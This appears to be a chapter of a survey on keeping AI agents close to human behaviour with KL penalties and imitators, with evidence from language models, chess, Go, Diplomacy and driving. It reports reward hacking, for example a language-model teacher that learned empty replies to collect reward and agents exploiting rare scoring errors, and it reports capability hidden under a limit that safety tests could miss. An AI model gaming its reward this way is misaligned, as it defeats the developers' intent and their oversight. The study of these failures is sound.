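The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed weight. A low weight didn't restrain the agent once it had found a strategy that scored well, and a weight high enough to do so kept it from learning much. So they built a policy with a strict KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model produces).

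With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the scoring model rated its empty replies as neutral, worth half a point each. This was a safer way to get reward than risking an unhappy reply. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more empty exchanges into the conversation. An allowance of 10 nats wasn't enough to change the spacing or guarantee that the teacher's replies were always empty, but the teacher used nearly all of it trying to establish the same pattern.

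Most of the teacher's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies. After several silent turns, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. In the theorem, likewise, switching to a simple behavior adds some divergence once, and continuing it adds very little.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it favored the agent with the larger allowance.

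| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the imitator | 11% | 4% |
| 10 nats against the imitator | 15% | 29% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% | 14% |

An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator does in only one of every e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. This is because the minimum divergence needed to always do something that the imitator does with probability p is ln(1/p). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people the imitator had learned from.

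This is a judgment about plausibility, since nobody counted the conversations. The argument is also weaker because the 10-nat agents were not reliably silent. If an agent did something in only half its conversations, 10 nats would be enough even if the imitator did it in only about one in two billion conversations. The small number of nats needed to continue a silence is better evidence, because the researchers could measure it directly.

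Making the conversation longer did not help, even though the same allowance had to cover more words. The researchers doubled the length to 512 tokens, which halved the allowance per token, and trained the agents further. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The agent had already used some of its allowance to establish the pattern, so a longer conversation only gave it more time to benefit.

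The experiment doesn't confirm every part of the theory. The theorem depends partly on high-scoring behavior being simple, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. The result was also no worse than a teacher who would probably seem condescending. The experiment does show that a real language model allows simple behavior that people would rarely choose, and that training can find it.

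### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

Some neural networks make the opposite mistake in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied imitators for simulated robots, including a robot hand that opens a door. These imitators predict an average movement and a variance, which represents how much the expert's movements might differ from that average. The variance fell to nearly zero away from the expert's recorded movements, where it should have grown because the imitator had less data.

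A KL penalty based on such an imitator becomes extremely harsh. For this type of policy, the divergence includes the squared difference between the agent's average movement and the imitator's, divided by twice the imitator's variance. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 nats when the imitator's standard deviation is 0.5 and 1,250 nats when it is 0.01. The agent then has to follow the imitator's guess, which is poor because the situation is new. Rudner and colleagues found that training became slow and unstable and produced worse agents.

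Setting a minimum variance stops the penalty from becoming extremely large, but the imitator's uncertainty still doesn't increase as it gets further from the data. Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty does increase with that distance, and their agents learned much better.

The idealized results therefore don't carry over directly to every imitator. In the robot experiments, the KL penalty was too strict in new situations, while Cohen and colleagues' agent exploited an imitator that left too many actions possible. An imitator that accurately reflects its uncertainty in new situations would solve the robots' problem but make the other one worse. It spreads its probability over more actions, so the KL penalty for choosing among them is smaller. This helps the agent learn, but it also loosens the limit on its behavior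 where people have given the least guidance.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' proposed repair is to have the imitator ask a person when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over more actions. They take the design from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, whose imitator makes each decision in three steps:

1. It ranks the possible models of the human by how well the evidence supports them. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
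2. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the human to choose.

Suppose three models remain. They give action A probabilities of 70%, 65% and 60%, and give the rest to action B. The imitator does A 60% of the time, does B 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 10%. If any of the three models gave A a probability of zero, the imitator would never choose A on its own.

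As long as the true model of the human is among those that remain, the imitator never overestimates the probability of anything the human might do. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the human. The agent will never take an action that the human would never take, however new the situation. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

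The developer's choice of α determines the chance that the true model stays on the list throughout. For that chance to be at least 99%, α must be less than a hundredth of the true model's starting weight. If that weight was one in a million, α must be below one in 100 million. A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask more often. All of this assumes that the true model was on the list to begin with.

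The main drawback is that somebody has to be available to answer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls toward zero, in the sense that its cube, summed over an unlimited number of steps, is finite. That still allows a lot of questions. For example, a probability of 1/t^0.4 at step t would satisfy the theorem and produce about 6,600 questions in the first million steps.

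They illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, the agent randomly decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, using probabilities that suit the client. A client quits if there is strong evidence that the recommendations don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client ever quit. About three steps in eight involved a request, so it needed help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

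That is encouraging, but the example is tiny and the true model was on the list. Nobody knows how to run the method efficiently with anything like a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the list of possible humans. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. Models trained on similar data could all be wrong about the same new situation, and then their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

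An agent that uses this imitator must also be able to stop without choosing an action, because in an extreme case the remaining models could disagree so completely that no action is allowed. Giving unfinished tasks a score of zero would encourage the agent to act whenever it could, but in some situations it would still have to wait for a person.

### Rare, enormous scoring errors

A KL penalty can fail even if the imitator copies people perfectly, because the score can contain errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether it fails depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that their probability falls less quickly than exponentially as they get larger, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence from the imitator arbitrarily close to zero, while doing no better than the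 imitator at what people want.

Suppose that, for the imitator, the chance of an error greater than t points is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 points then happen once in a million answers. An agent that raises this to once in 100 gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 0.08 nats. If it aims for errors above a million points, it needs one only once in 100,000 answers to gain the same 10 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. Larger errors therefore let the agent gain as much while staying closer to the imitator.

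This doesn't work with "light-tailed" errors, because extreme errors become rare too quickly. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), gaining 10 points in this way would take about 10 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality has no ceiling.

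They also tested two open models that score language models' answers. The scores appeared to be light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that would fool the larger scoring model and found no efficient exploit. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points.

This is reassuring about those two models, but both were fairly small, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real scoring errors are not independent of quality. They also think the worst outcome is avoidable, because a policy that gets high scores for useless output at low divergence is only one of many that do well under the penalty. They consider this outcome more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. An agent that gets enormous scores from rare scoring errors loses little by letting its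 ordinary answers get worse, and it can use the freed divergence to exploit larger errors.

A cap on the score prevents this failure, but it would not have helped with the silent teacher, whose reward for each reply never went above 1. That agent exploited the imitator's uncertainty, so it did not need an enormous error in the score.

Another approach is to adjust the scoring model so that it tends not to overrate answers, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. Agents did much better with a KL penalty than without one when the scoring model was ordinary, but they did better without the penalty when the model was adjusted this way. However, without the penalty, nothing keeps the agents' behavior human-like.

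### Limiting where the agent ends up

A series of ordinary-looking actions can lead to a situation that people would never reach. A program that gives a diabetic patient slightly more insulin than a doctor would might look human at every dose, while the patient's blood sugar drifts to a level that no doctor would allow. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes comparing the agent with a reference policy on how often it reaches each situation, as well as what it does there, and limiting the difference.

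They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the factor by which the agent has raised each probability, then subtracts 1. KL averages the logarithm of that factor, so large increases count for much more under chi-squared. Consider an agent that copies the imitator 99% of the time and otherwise causes a catastrophe to which the imitator assigns a one-in-a-trillion probability. Its KL divergence is smaller than that of a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, compared with 99 for the quantilizer. In the example with heavy tails, exploiting more extreme scoring errors requires less KL divergence, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 at both thresholds.

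Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the score is correlated with the true goal under the reference policy, then the score minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on how much the agent really improves. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty must be. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and a language model, using a discriminator to estimate the divergence. In all four, limiting the situations the agent reached gave better true results than limiting its individual choices. In some, they had trouble finding any setting of the usual penalty that prevented gaming and still allowed a meaningful improvement.

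Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) say in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that that method's worst-case guarantee is weak. They train the agent against the worst true goal that would still have the assumed correlation with the score. In five test environments, their agents did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

Neither method solves the problem of new situations. The correlation covers only situations the reference policy reaches, and in others the score can be wrong by any amount. Liu and colleagues limit their guarantee to agents that only do things the reference policy might also do. If the reference is an imitator like Mixtral, which gives at least a little probability to almost any text, an agent can meet that condition and still do things no person would.

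## What the limit costs in ability

In some tasks, limiting an AI to human-like behavior doesn't reduce its ability. The navigation agent that passed for human reached its target as quickly as those that didn't pass. But people run to a target about as well as anyone could want. A loss of ability is easier to see in board games, where there are better moves than the ones people usually find and researchers can measure both skill and human-likeness.

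Chess players have Elo ratings, which run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the strongest professionals. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time. The usual measure of human-likeness is move-matching accuracy, which is how often a model's top prediction is the move the person played.

Nobody expects 100% accuracy. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. If players choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%, even a perfect model can be right only 60% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes accuracy for missing the natural variability of human decisions. An agent that always plays the more common move gets the highest achievable score, although no group of people plays that way.

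### Why imitators play worse than the people they copy

Maia, released in 2020, is a family of nine chess models. Each imitates players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and was trained on 12 million of their games, according to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia*.

A model that imitates weak players can play better than they do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, report that the weakest Maia chess models seem to outplay the people they copy, as long as they nearly always choose the move they predict is most likely. Individual players make their own odd mistakes, and a model that plays the most common choice avoids many of them.

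But the models improve much less from one rating band to the next than the players do. The strongest, Maia1900, is rated hundreds of points below the players it learned from, except in bullet games, where people have hardly any time to think. In Go, imitators that learned from the games of masters and top experts have likewise reached only the middle of the expert range on online servers.

The likely reason is that strong players work out how the opponent could reply, and reject a natural-looking move if it loses a piece three moves later. Maia predicts a move from the position without playing out any continuations. It learned from game records, which contain the moves people made but not the lines they considered and rejected. One oversight can lose a game, so a model can agree with a strong player on most moves and still lose to that player nearly every time.

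*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model that learned from 91 million games and matched 55.7% of human moves, against 51.6% for Maia. Yet when Allie played by prediction alone against people rated above 2400, it scored only 11%, about the same as Maia. Even when it was set to imitate a 2500-rated player and always choose the likeliest move, it lost three quarters of its games against these opponents. It gave away pieces in ways that strong players don't, so in this case playing better would also have made it more human-like.

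### Search tied to human play

Jacob and colleagues gave the imitators a way to look ahead, called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations:

1. It follows a line of play from the current position. At each point it picks the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average result of the lines it has already tried through that move, and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves the imitator considers likely, and it shrinks each time the program tries the move again.
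2. When it reaches a position it hasn't seen, it estimates who is winning, using a model trained on the outcomes of human games.
3. It updates the averages for every move on that line and starts again.
4. After 50 rounds, it plays a move at random, in proportion to how often it tried each one.

A constant, c, sets the size of the bonus. The larger c is, the more the program follows the imitator rather than its own estimates. The program acts approximately like an agent that maximizes its expected result minus a KL penalty, with c controlling the penalty's weight.

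The table shows how the results changed as Jacob and colleagues relaxed the requirement to stay close to human play. In chess, the imitator was Maia1900 and the test was to predict the moves of 1900-rated players. In Go, both the imitator and the test used professional games.

| Weight on the imitator (c) | Chess: moves matched | Chess: wins against imitator | Go: moves matched | Go: wins against imitator |
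|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As c falls to 2, the agent becomes both stronger and more human-like. Below that, it keeps getting stronger but becomes less human-like, and at c = 0.5 it matches people less often than the plain imitator does. A developer who starts from pure imitation can therefore make the agent much stronger before it starts to become less human-like. The agent's 88% win rate against the imitator corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo points, but Jacob and colleagues did not measure its win rate against people.

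The turning point comes slightly earlier on a stricter measure. Jacob and colleagues also checked how much probability the agent gave to the moves people actually made, which accounts for more than its first choice. By that measure, c = 2 was still better than no search in both games, but c = 1 was no better. The settings that won more than 90% of games were at best about as human-like as the imitator.

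Search helped most with stronger players in slower games, where people have more reason and time to calculate. For 1100-rated players, search raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points at best, and the loosest setting lowered it from 51.1% to 47.4%. For 1900-rated players, the gain grew from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest games.

This kind of search has a weakness as a safety measure because its implicit penalty is the KL divergence with the imitator first and the agent second, the reverse of the usual order. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the agent neglects something people do, and it stays finite when the agent does something people never do. An agent that copies the imitator 99% of the time and makes a move people never make the other 1% has a divergence of only about 0.01 nats. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty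 made little difference to how well their agents played, but it would matter greatly for a limit meant to exclude rare catastrophes.

Programs with no tie to human play are much less human-like. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of the Go program KataGo, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman, and found that they matched only about 35% to 43% of professional moves. Superhuman skill can't be the whole reason for the mismatch, since the weakest version was only as strong as a good amateur.

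### Keeping up with the strongest players

Zhang and colleagues added the same kind of search to Allie, but varied the amount. Allie also predicts how long a person would think about each position, and it searches longer when a person would think longer. They tested it in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on the chess site Lichess.

| Version of Allie | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average gap from opponents' ratings |
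|---|---|---|
| No search | 2136 | 127 |
| Same search for every move | 2318 | 80 |
| More search where people think longer | 2528 | 49 |

Both kinds of search used about the same computing power overall, and both matched 55.9% of human moves, slightly more than Allie without search. Allie gained nearly 400 points against players in the top 0.4% of the site with no measurable loss of human-likeness. But the players knew they were facing a program, so this wasn't a Turing test. Several complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses when only one move was reasonable.

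Since then, imitators have improved even without search. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine Maia models with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The new model matched 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best of the three original models tested. It is also more consistent. As the rating setting goes up, the probability of the correct move rises steadily in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original models.

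Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), matches 57.1% of human moves without search, although it is less than a quarter the size of Allie. The same network design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. Their results support this for the network design, but don't show that a single agent can achieve both, because they trained one model on human games and another on games that a chess program played against itself.

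Even Maia-3 has difficulty predicting the moves of the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes 16 candidate moves from Maia-3 and has the chess engine Stockfish evaluate each one. A small model trained on human games then uses these evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy in fast games from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was far smaller at lower ratings and almost disappeared below 2800. This fits the idea that calculation matters most at the top, but Matilda lacked engine evaluations for most fast games below 2800, so it had little chance to improve on Maia-3 there.

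Carlson also reports that even for players rated above 3000, the move the person played was among Maia-3's 16 candidates 99.7% of the time. The best human players are better mainly at choosing among plausible moves, and very rarely play implausible ones. Sixteen is a generous allowance when a typical position has a few dozen legal moves, but the result suggests that a limit excluding only implausible moves would do little to weaken an agent until it was about as good as the best people.

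### Skill that the limit hides

An agent that plays like a weak player may still have the information it needs to play well. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which the chess model Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting, so the model still represented the threats it failed to act on.

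Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, about 8% of the model. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. This shows that a limit can lower an agent's performance without reducing its knowledge. Somebody who wanted the skill back might need to change very little, and a safety test of the limited agent could badly underestimate its ability. The result doesn't mean that a small change turns a novice into an expert at chess in general, because the researchers chose positions that the model could already solve at a higher setting and trained a separate final layer for each concept.

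### Diplodocus and the loose limit

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Players can rarely succeed without cooperating, but in the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

An agent that has to cooperate with people gains from behaving in ways they understand. Jacob and colleagues found that adding a light KL penalty to a Diplomacy agent's search raised its score by about 5% and made its moves more human-like. With a heavier penalty, the agent predicted human moves as well as the plain imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much.

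In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this kind of penalty during both training and play. They entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. Each agent played 50 games.

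| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat an imitator | 23% | 6 |
| DORA, trained only against itself | 13% | 32 |

The seven players' scores in a game add up to 100%, so an average player gets about 14%. DORA's poor result suggests that ignoring human conventions itself lowers a player's score when the other players are human. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, but it was at least as good as the experts in the tournament.

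They also showed three Diplomacy experts games played by all four agents, without saying which agent played which game. Each expert named a version of Diplodocus as the most human-like. But one noticed that Diplodocus-Low made some plays "you would not expect from a human player", and thought these were stronger than a person's.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero (a later agent that could also negotiate in words), describes some of these plays in *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets, which left its western border weak. The plan depended on France not attacking, and most people playing France didn't, because the German fleets didn't seem to threaten them. Once, playing England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, so it could build no new units. It later recaptured territory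 there and finished in a very strong position.

The limit allowed this because it was extremely loose. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own orders with a penalty weight of 0.0001, on a score that runs from 0 to 1. Under the KL penalty formula, if one plan is expected to score 0.001 more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The options it considered also came from a network that training had moved away from human play. Diplodocus used heavier weights to predict the other players, so its model of people was much more human-like than its own choices.

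Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on rewards maximizes its average result, while people give more weight to the worst that could happen. Zijlstra's reaction supports this. He now uses milder versions of the agent's ideas. He suspects its German opening would improve his average, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. A loose limit can therefore remove human caution along with human error. That may be good strategy in a board game, but elsewhere other people may depend on the margin of safety the agent gives up.

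### Move 37

A tight limit would also exclude some of the best ideas AI has produced. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from an early age to do this only on the third or fourth line. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, recalls that some people thought the operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant and helped AlphaGo win the game.

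Suppose a professional would make such a move once in 10,000 similar positions. A discriminator trained on professional games would almost certainly reject it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it at most once in 100 such positions. An agent under a KL limit could always play it if the limit were at least ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. But the same limit would also let the agent always do something disastrous that people do equally rarely, because measuring how unusual an action is doesn't show whether it is brilliant or terrible.

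AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver describes how, over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some with better ones it found itself. If it had been required to imitate people closely, it would have kept using the human sequences.

What counts as human-like also changes. Go professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences. In poker, the program Libratus beat top players in 2017 partly by making enormous bets into small pots, which experts had associated with bad players. Such bets have since become much more common in high-stakes games. They would be plausible under an imitator trained on recent games, but not under one trained on games from 2015. But people learned these ideas from agents that weren't limited to human-like play. If every agent had been limited that way,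 the standard might not have changed.

In Go, the limit would have reduced ability with almost no benefit, because the rules determine exactly who has won and a strange move can't hurt anybody. The same reasoning applies wherever a reliable check exists. Dharna and colleagues mention algorithms whose proposed scientific experiments seemed impossible at first, but researchers later validated them. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, and the steps can be correct even if no mathematician would have thought of them.

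But such a check covers only the finished proof, not what else an agent did while looking for it, such as which computers it used or whether it had permission to use them. A developer could reasonably let an agent write proofs that no person would write and still hold it to ordinary human conduct in everything else. Most work, from medical advice to running a company, has no automatic checker like Lean.

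### Raising the ceiling

The people an agent imitates don't have to work alone. In Christiano's bootstrapping plan, they have help from earlier AI systems. A Go player who could consult a strong program could easily play move 37.

If the people who set the standard can use a program's help, the standard becomes less human the more they rely on it. Carlson ran into this problem by accident when collecting games by players rated above 3000. Before filtering, between 76% and 98% of the moves came from accounts that were openly chess programs or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. An imitator trained on all of these moves would have played superhuman chess, and a judge who used them as the human reference would have accepted almost anything an engine does. The limit still gives some protection if the person understands and approves each suggestion, but it is no safer than the program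 if the person just copies it.

A developer can also get past the ceiling by using many imitators at once. Thousands of copies of a model with ordinary professional skill can run day and night, and for many projects that may be enough. Allie's search is a small example. It combined about 50 estimates per move, all from a model trained only on human games, and this added nearly 400 points against the strongest opponents.

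Rare insights are harder to get this way. If one worker in 10,000 would think of a certain idea, 10,000 independent workers have about a 63% chance of producing it. Copies of the same imitator share blind spots, so their chance may be lower. A person or a program also has to recognize the idea when it appears. Lean can do this for a proof, but when AlphaGo played move 37, the DeepMind staff watching in London were unsure of its purpose for the next hour or two.

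Picking the best of 10,000 attempts also weakens the limit, because it can make a harmful plan that scores well up to 10,000 times as likely.

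## Driving and the choice of which humans to copy

A developer who wants a chess program to play like strong humans can identify them by their ratings. Drivers have no such rating, and what they usually do isn't always what they should do. "Drive like a human" could mean driving like the average person or like the "reasonable person" of the law. Rane points out that the average person may occasionally text while driving, whereas the reasonable person would not.

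In 2022 Tesla recalled a feature of its driver-assistance software that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs. Many drivers do the same, so the behavior was human-like, but it was also illegal.

A limit based on typical drivers can even make a bad habit more common. Suppose 60% of drivers at a quiet junction stop at the sign and 40% roll through. An agent that always stops has a KL divergence from these drivers of about 0.5 nats, and one that always rolls through has about 0.9, so the limit barely distinguishes the two. If the score rewards short trips, a quantilizer with q = 0.4 will roll through every time.

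### Why a car should be predictable

The best reason to want a self-driving car to drive like a human is that people have to share the road with it. Drivers constantly guess what others will do, such as whether the car ahead will brake for a yellow light. A car with excellent reactions can still cause a crash by doing something the driver behind didn't expect.

*Turing in the Driver's Seat*, by Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues, cites reports that in most collisions involving self-driving cars, a human driver rear-ended the self-driving car. This fits the idea that people misjudge what these cars will do, but it is weak evidence, because even a car that never hit anything would sometimes be hit, and those would be its only collisions.

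Predictability is a particular problem for agents that learn by self-play (practicing with copies of themselves). Unlike a chess agent, which only has to win, a driving agent also has to fit in with everyone else on the road, and copies of one agent can settle on habits that nobody else shares. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that such agents have no built-in reason to prefer one side of the road. Because they deal only with copies of themselves, they may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that agents trained purely to maximize a reward may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people.

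### Self-play with a little human data

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested whether a small KL penalty would help. They trained an imitator on 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's public recordings of real traffic, then trained agents by self-play in 200 nine-second recorded scenes. An agent earned one point for reaching the place where the recorded car ended up. If it crashed or left the road, the simulator removed it and it earned nothing. The reward didn't depend on lanes, speed or distance from other cars, because the researchers wanted the agents to learn how to handle these from the imitator.

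They then tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. In each run, an agent controlled one car while all the others repeated their recorded movements.

| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 44% | 14% | 19% |
| Self-play alone | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 76% | 15% | 9% |

The agent trained by self-play alone collided 9% of the time when every other car was a copy of it, but three times as often among recorded human drivers. The KL penalty nearly halved the agent's collisions with recorded drivers and helped it reach its goal more often. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that the penalized agent anticipated the other cars better and kept farther away from them.

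The penalized agent still collided about as often as the imitator, and it left the road slightly more often than the agent that had no human data. This was partly because the recordings were poor. When the researchers replayed the steering and acceleration they had inferred from the recordings, the cars went off the road more than 12% of the time. The agents learned to ignore most of these errors but copied some.

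Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained their imitator only on the cars that carried the recording equipment, because those cars' movements were measured most accurately. When controlling those cars, it reached its goal 73% of the time, compared with 48% for an imitator trained on randomly chosen vehicles. The gap probably reflects the quality of the measurements more than the skill of the drivers.

### Self-play without human data

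In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one driving model without any recordings of human driving. The model learned through self-play in their simulator, Gigaflow, covering 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. In a test where they set every car to put safety first, it averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. They compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers for human drivers in the United States.

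This comparison favors the model, because all the other traffic in the test consisted of copies of it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tried the model in 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, where the other cars followed the paths people had taken but a simple program controlled their speed. The model had 187 collisions. The researchers examined each one and judged that only five were both avoidable and the model's fault. That is impressive, although neither test included real people reacting to the model.

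The model did get some guidance about human driving through its reward. Agents earned more for staying centered in their lane and facing the right way, and lost points for running red lights or stop signs. The researchers varied the weight of each term from one simulated driver to the next, so some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. This taught the model to cope with bad drivers. It also lets users make the model more likely to run red lights by changing a setting, without retraining it.

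Gigaflow's reward therefore describes how people ought to drive, while Cornelisse and Vinitsky's imitator learned how people do drive. A developer who writes rules can leave out bad habits, but has to think of every rule that matters. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine separately tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward and call this approach brittle and labor-intensive. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to use Gigaflow's general approach to prepare a car for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The resulting models performed worse than Gigaflow's.

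*TerraZero* (2026) makes the opposite complaint about human data, that a penalty for straying from recorded driving keeps self-play from exploring beyond the recordings. The two approaches are compatible, however. The Gigaflow paper suggests combining self-play with recordings, and Eugene Vinitsky worked on both Gigaflow and the two studies with Cornelisse.

### Thirty minutes of driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with 20 billion simulated steps of practice instead of 140 million. Agents now lost a point for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers compared them with SMART, an imitator trained on all 52 days of Waymo's recordings. They counted collisions that were the agent's fault separately, since a replayed car can't brake and may drive into the agent from behind.

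| Agent | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and using 30 hours cut them no further. The remaining collisions were also less violent. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% without human data to 2.0% with it.

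The agent without human data was driving too fast. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, so an agent scores higher by arriving sooner. This agent finished its trips in an average of 3.8 seconds, while the penalized agent took 6.4. People want to arrive on time, but not normally as early as physically possible. The researchers hadn't meant to reward speeding, and a small amount of human data largely corrected the problem without a rule about speed. This is good evidence that a human-likeness limit can suppress a dangerous strategy that a flawed score rewards.

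But the penalized agent left the road about twice as often as the agent without human data. In the 200 most difficult scenes, penalized agents had at-fault collision rates of 2.1% to 2.8%, though they still did better than the other agents. Both studies also put the human policy first in the KL divergence, as the search method of Jacob and colleagues does in effect, so the penalty does little to exclude a rare maneuver that no person would attempt.

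### What a realism score leaves out

SMART drove the most realistically of the three but caused more than twice as many collisions as the agent with 30 minutes of data. The explanation lies in how the score works. It comes from a benchmark that Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, introduced to encourage better simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. The benchmark scores a model in four steps:

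1. The model receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times.
2. For each of nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions, the simulated values form a histogram.
3. The benchmark checks how much probability each histogram gives to what the real road users did.
4. It averages the results over all measures and scenes, with extra weight for collisions and leaving the road.

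In the 2023 version, random movement scored 0.155, continuing at the same speed and in the same direction scored 0.287, and the winning entry scored 0.645. An exact replay of what happened scored only 0.722, because the histograms pool values from different moments in a scene and so can't give full probability to what a driver did at each one.

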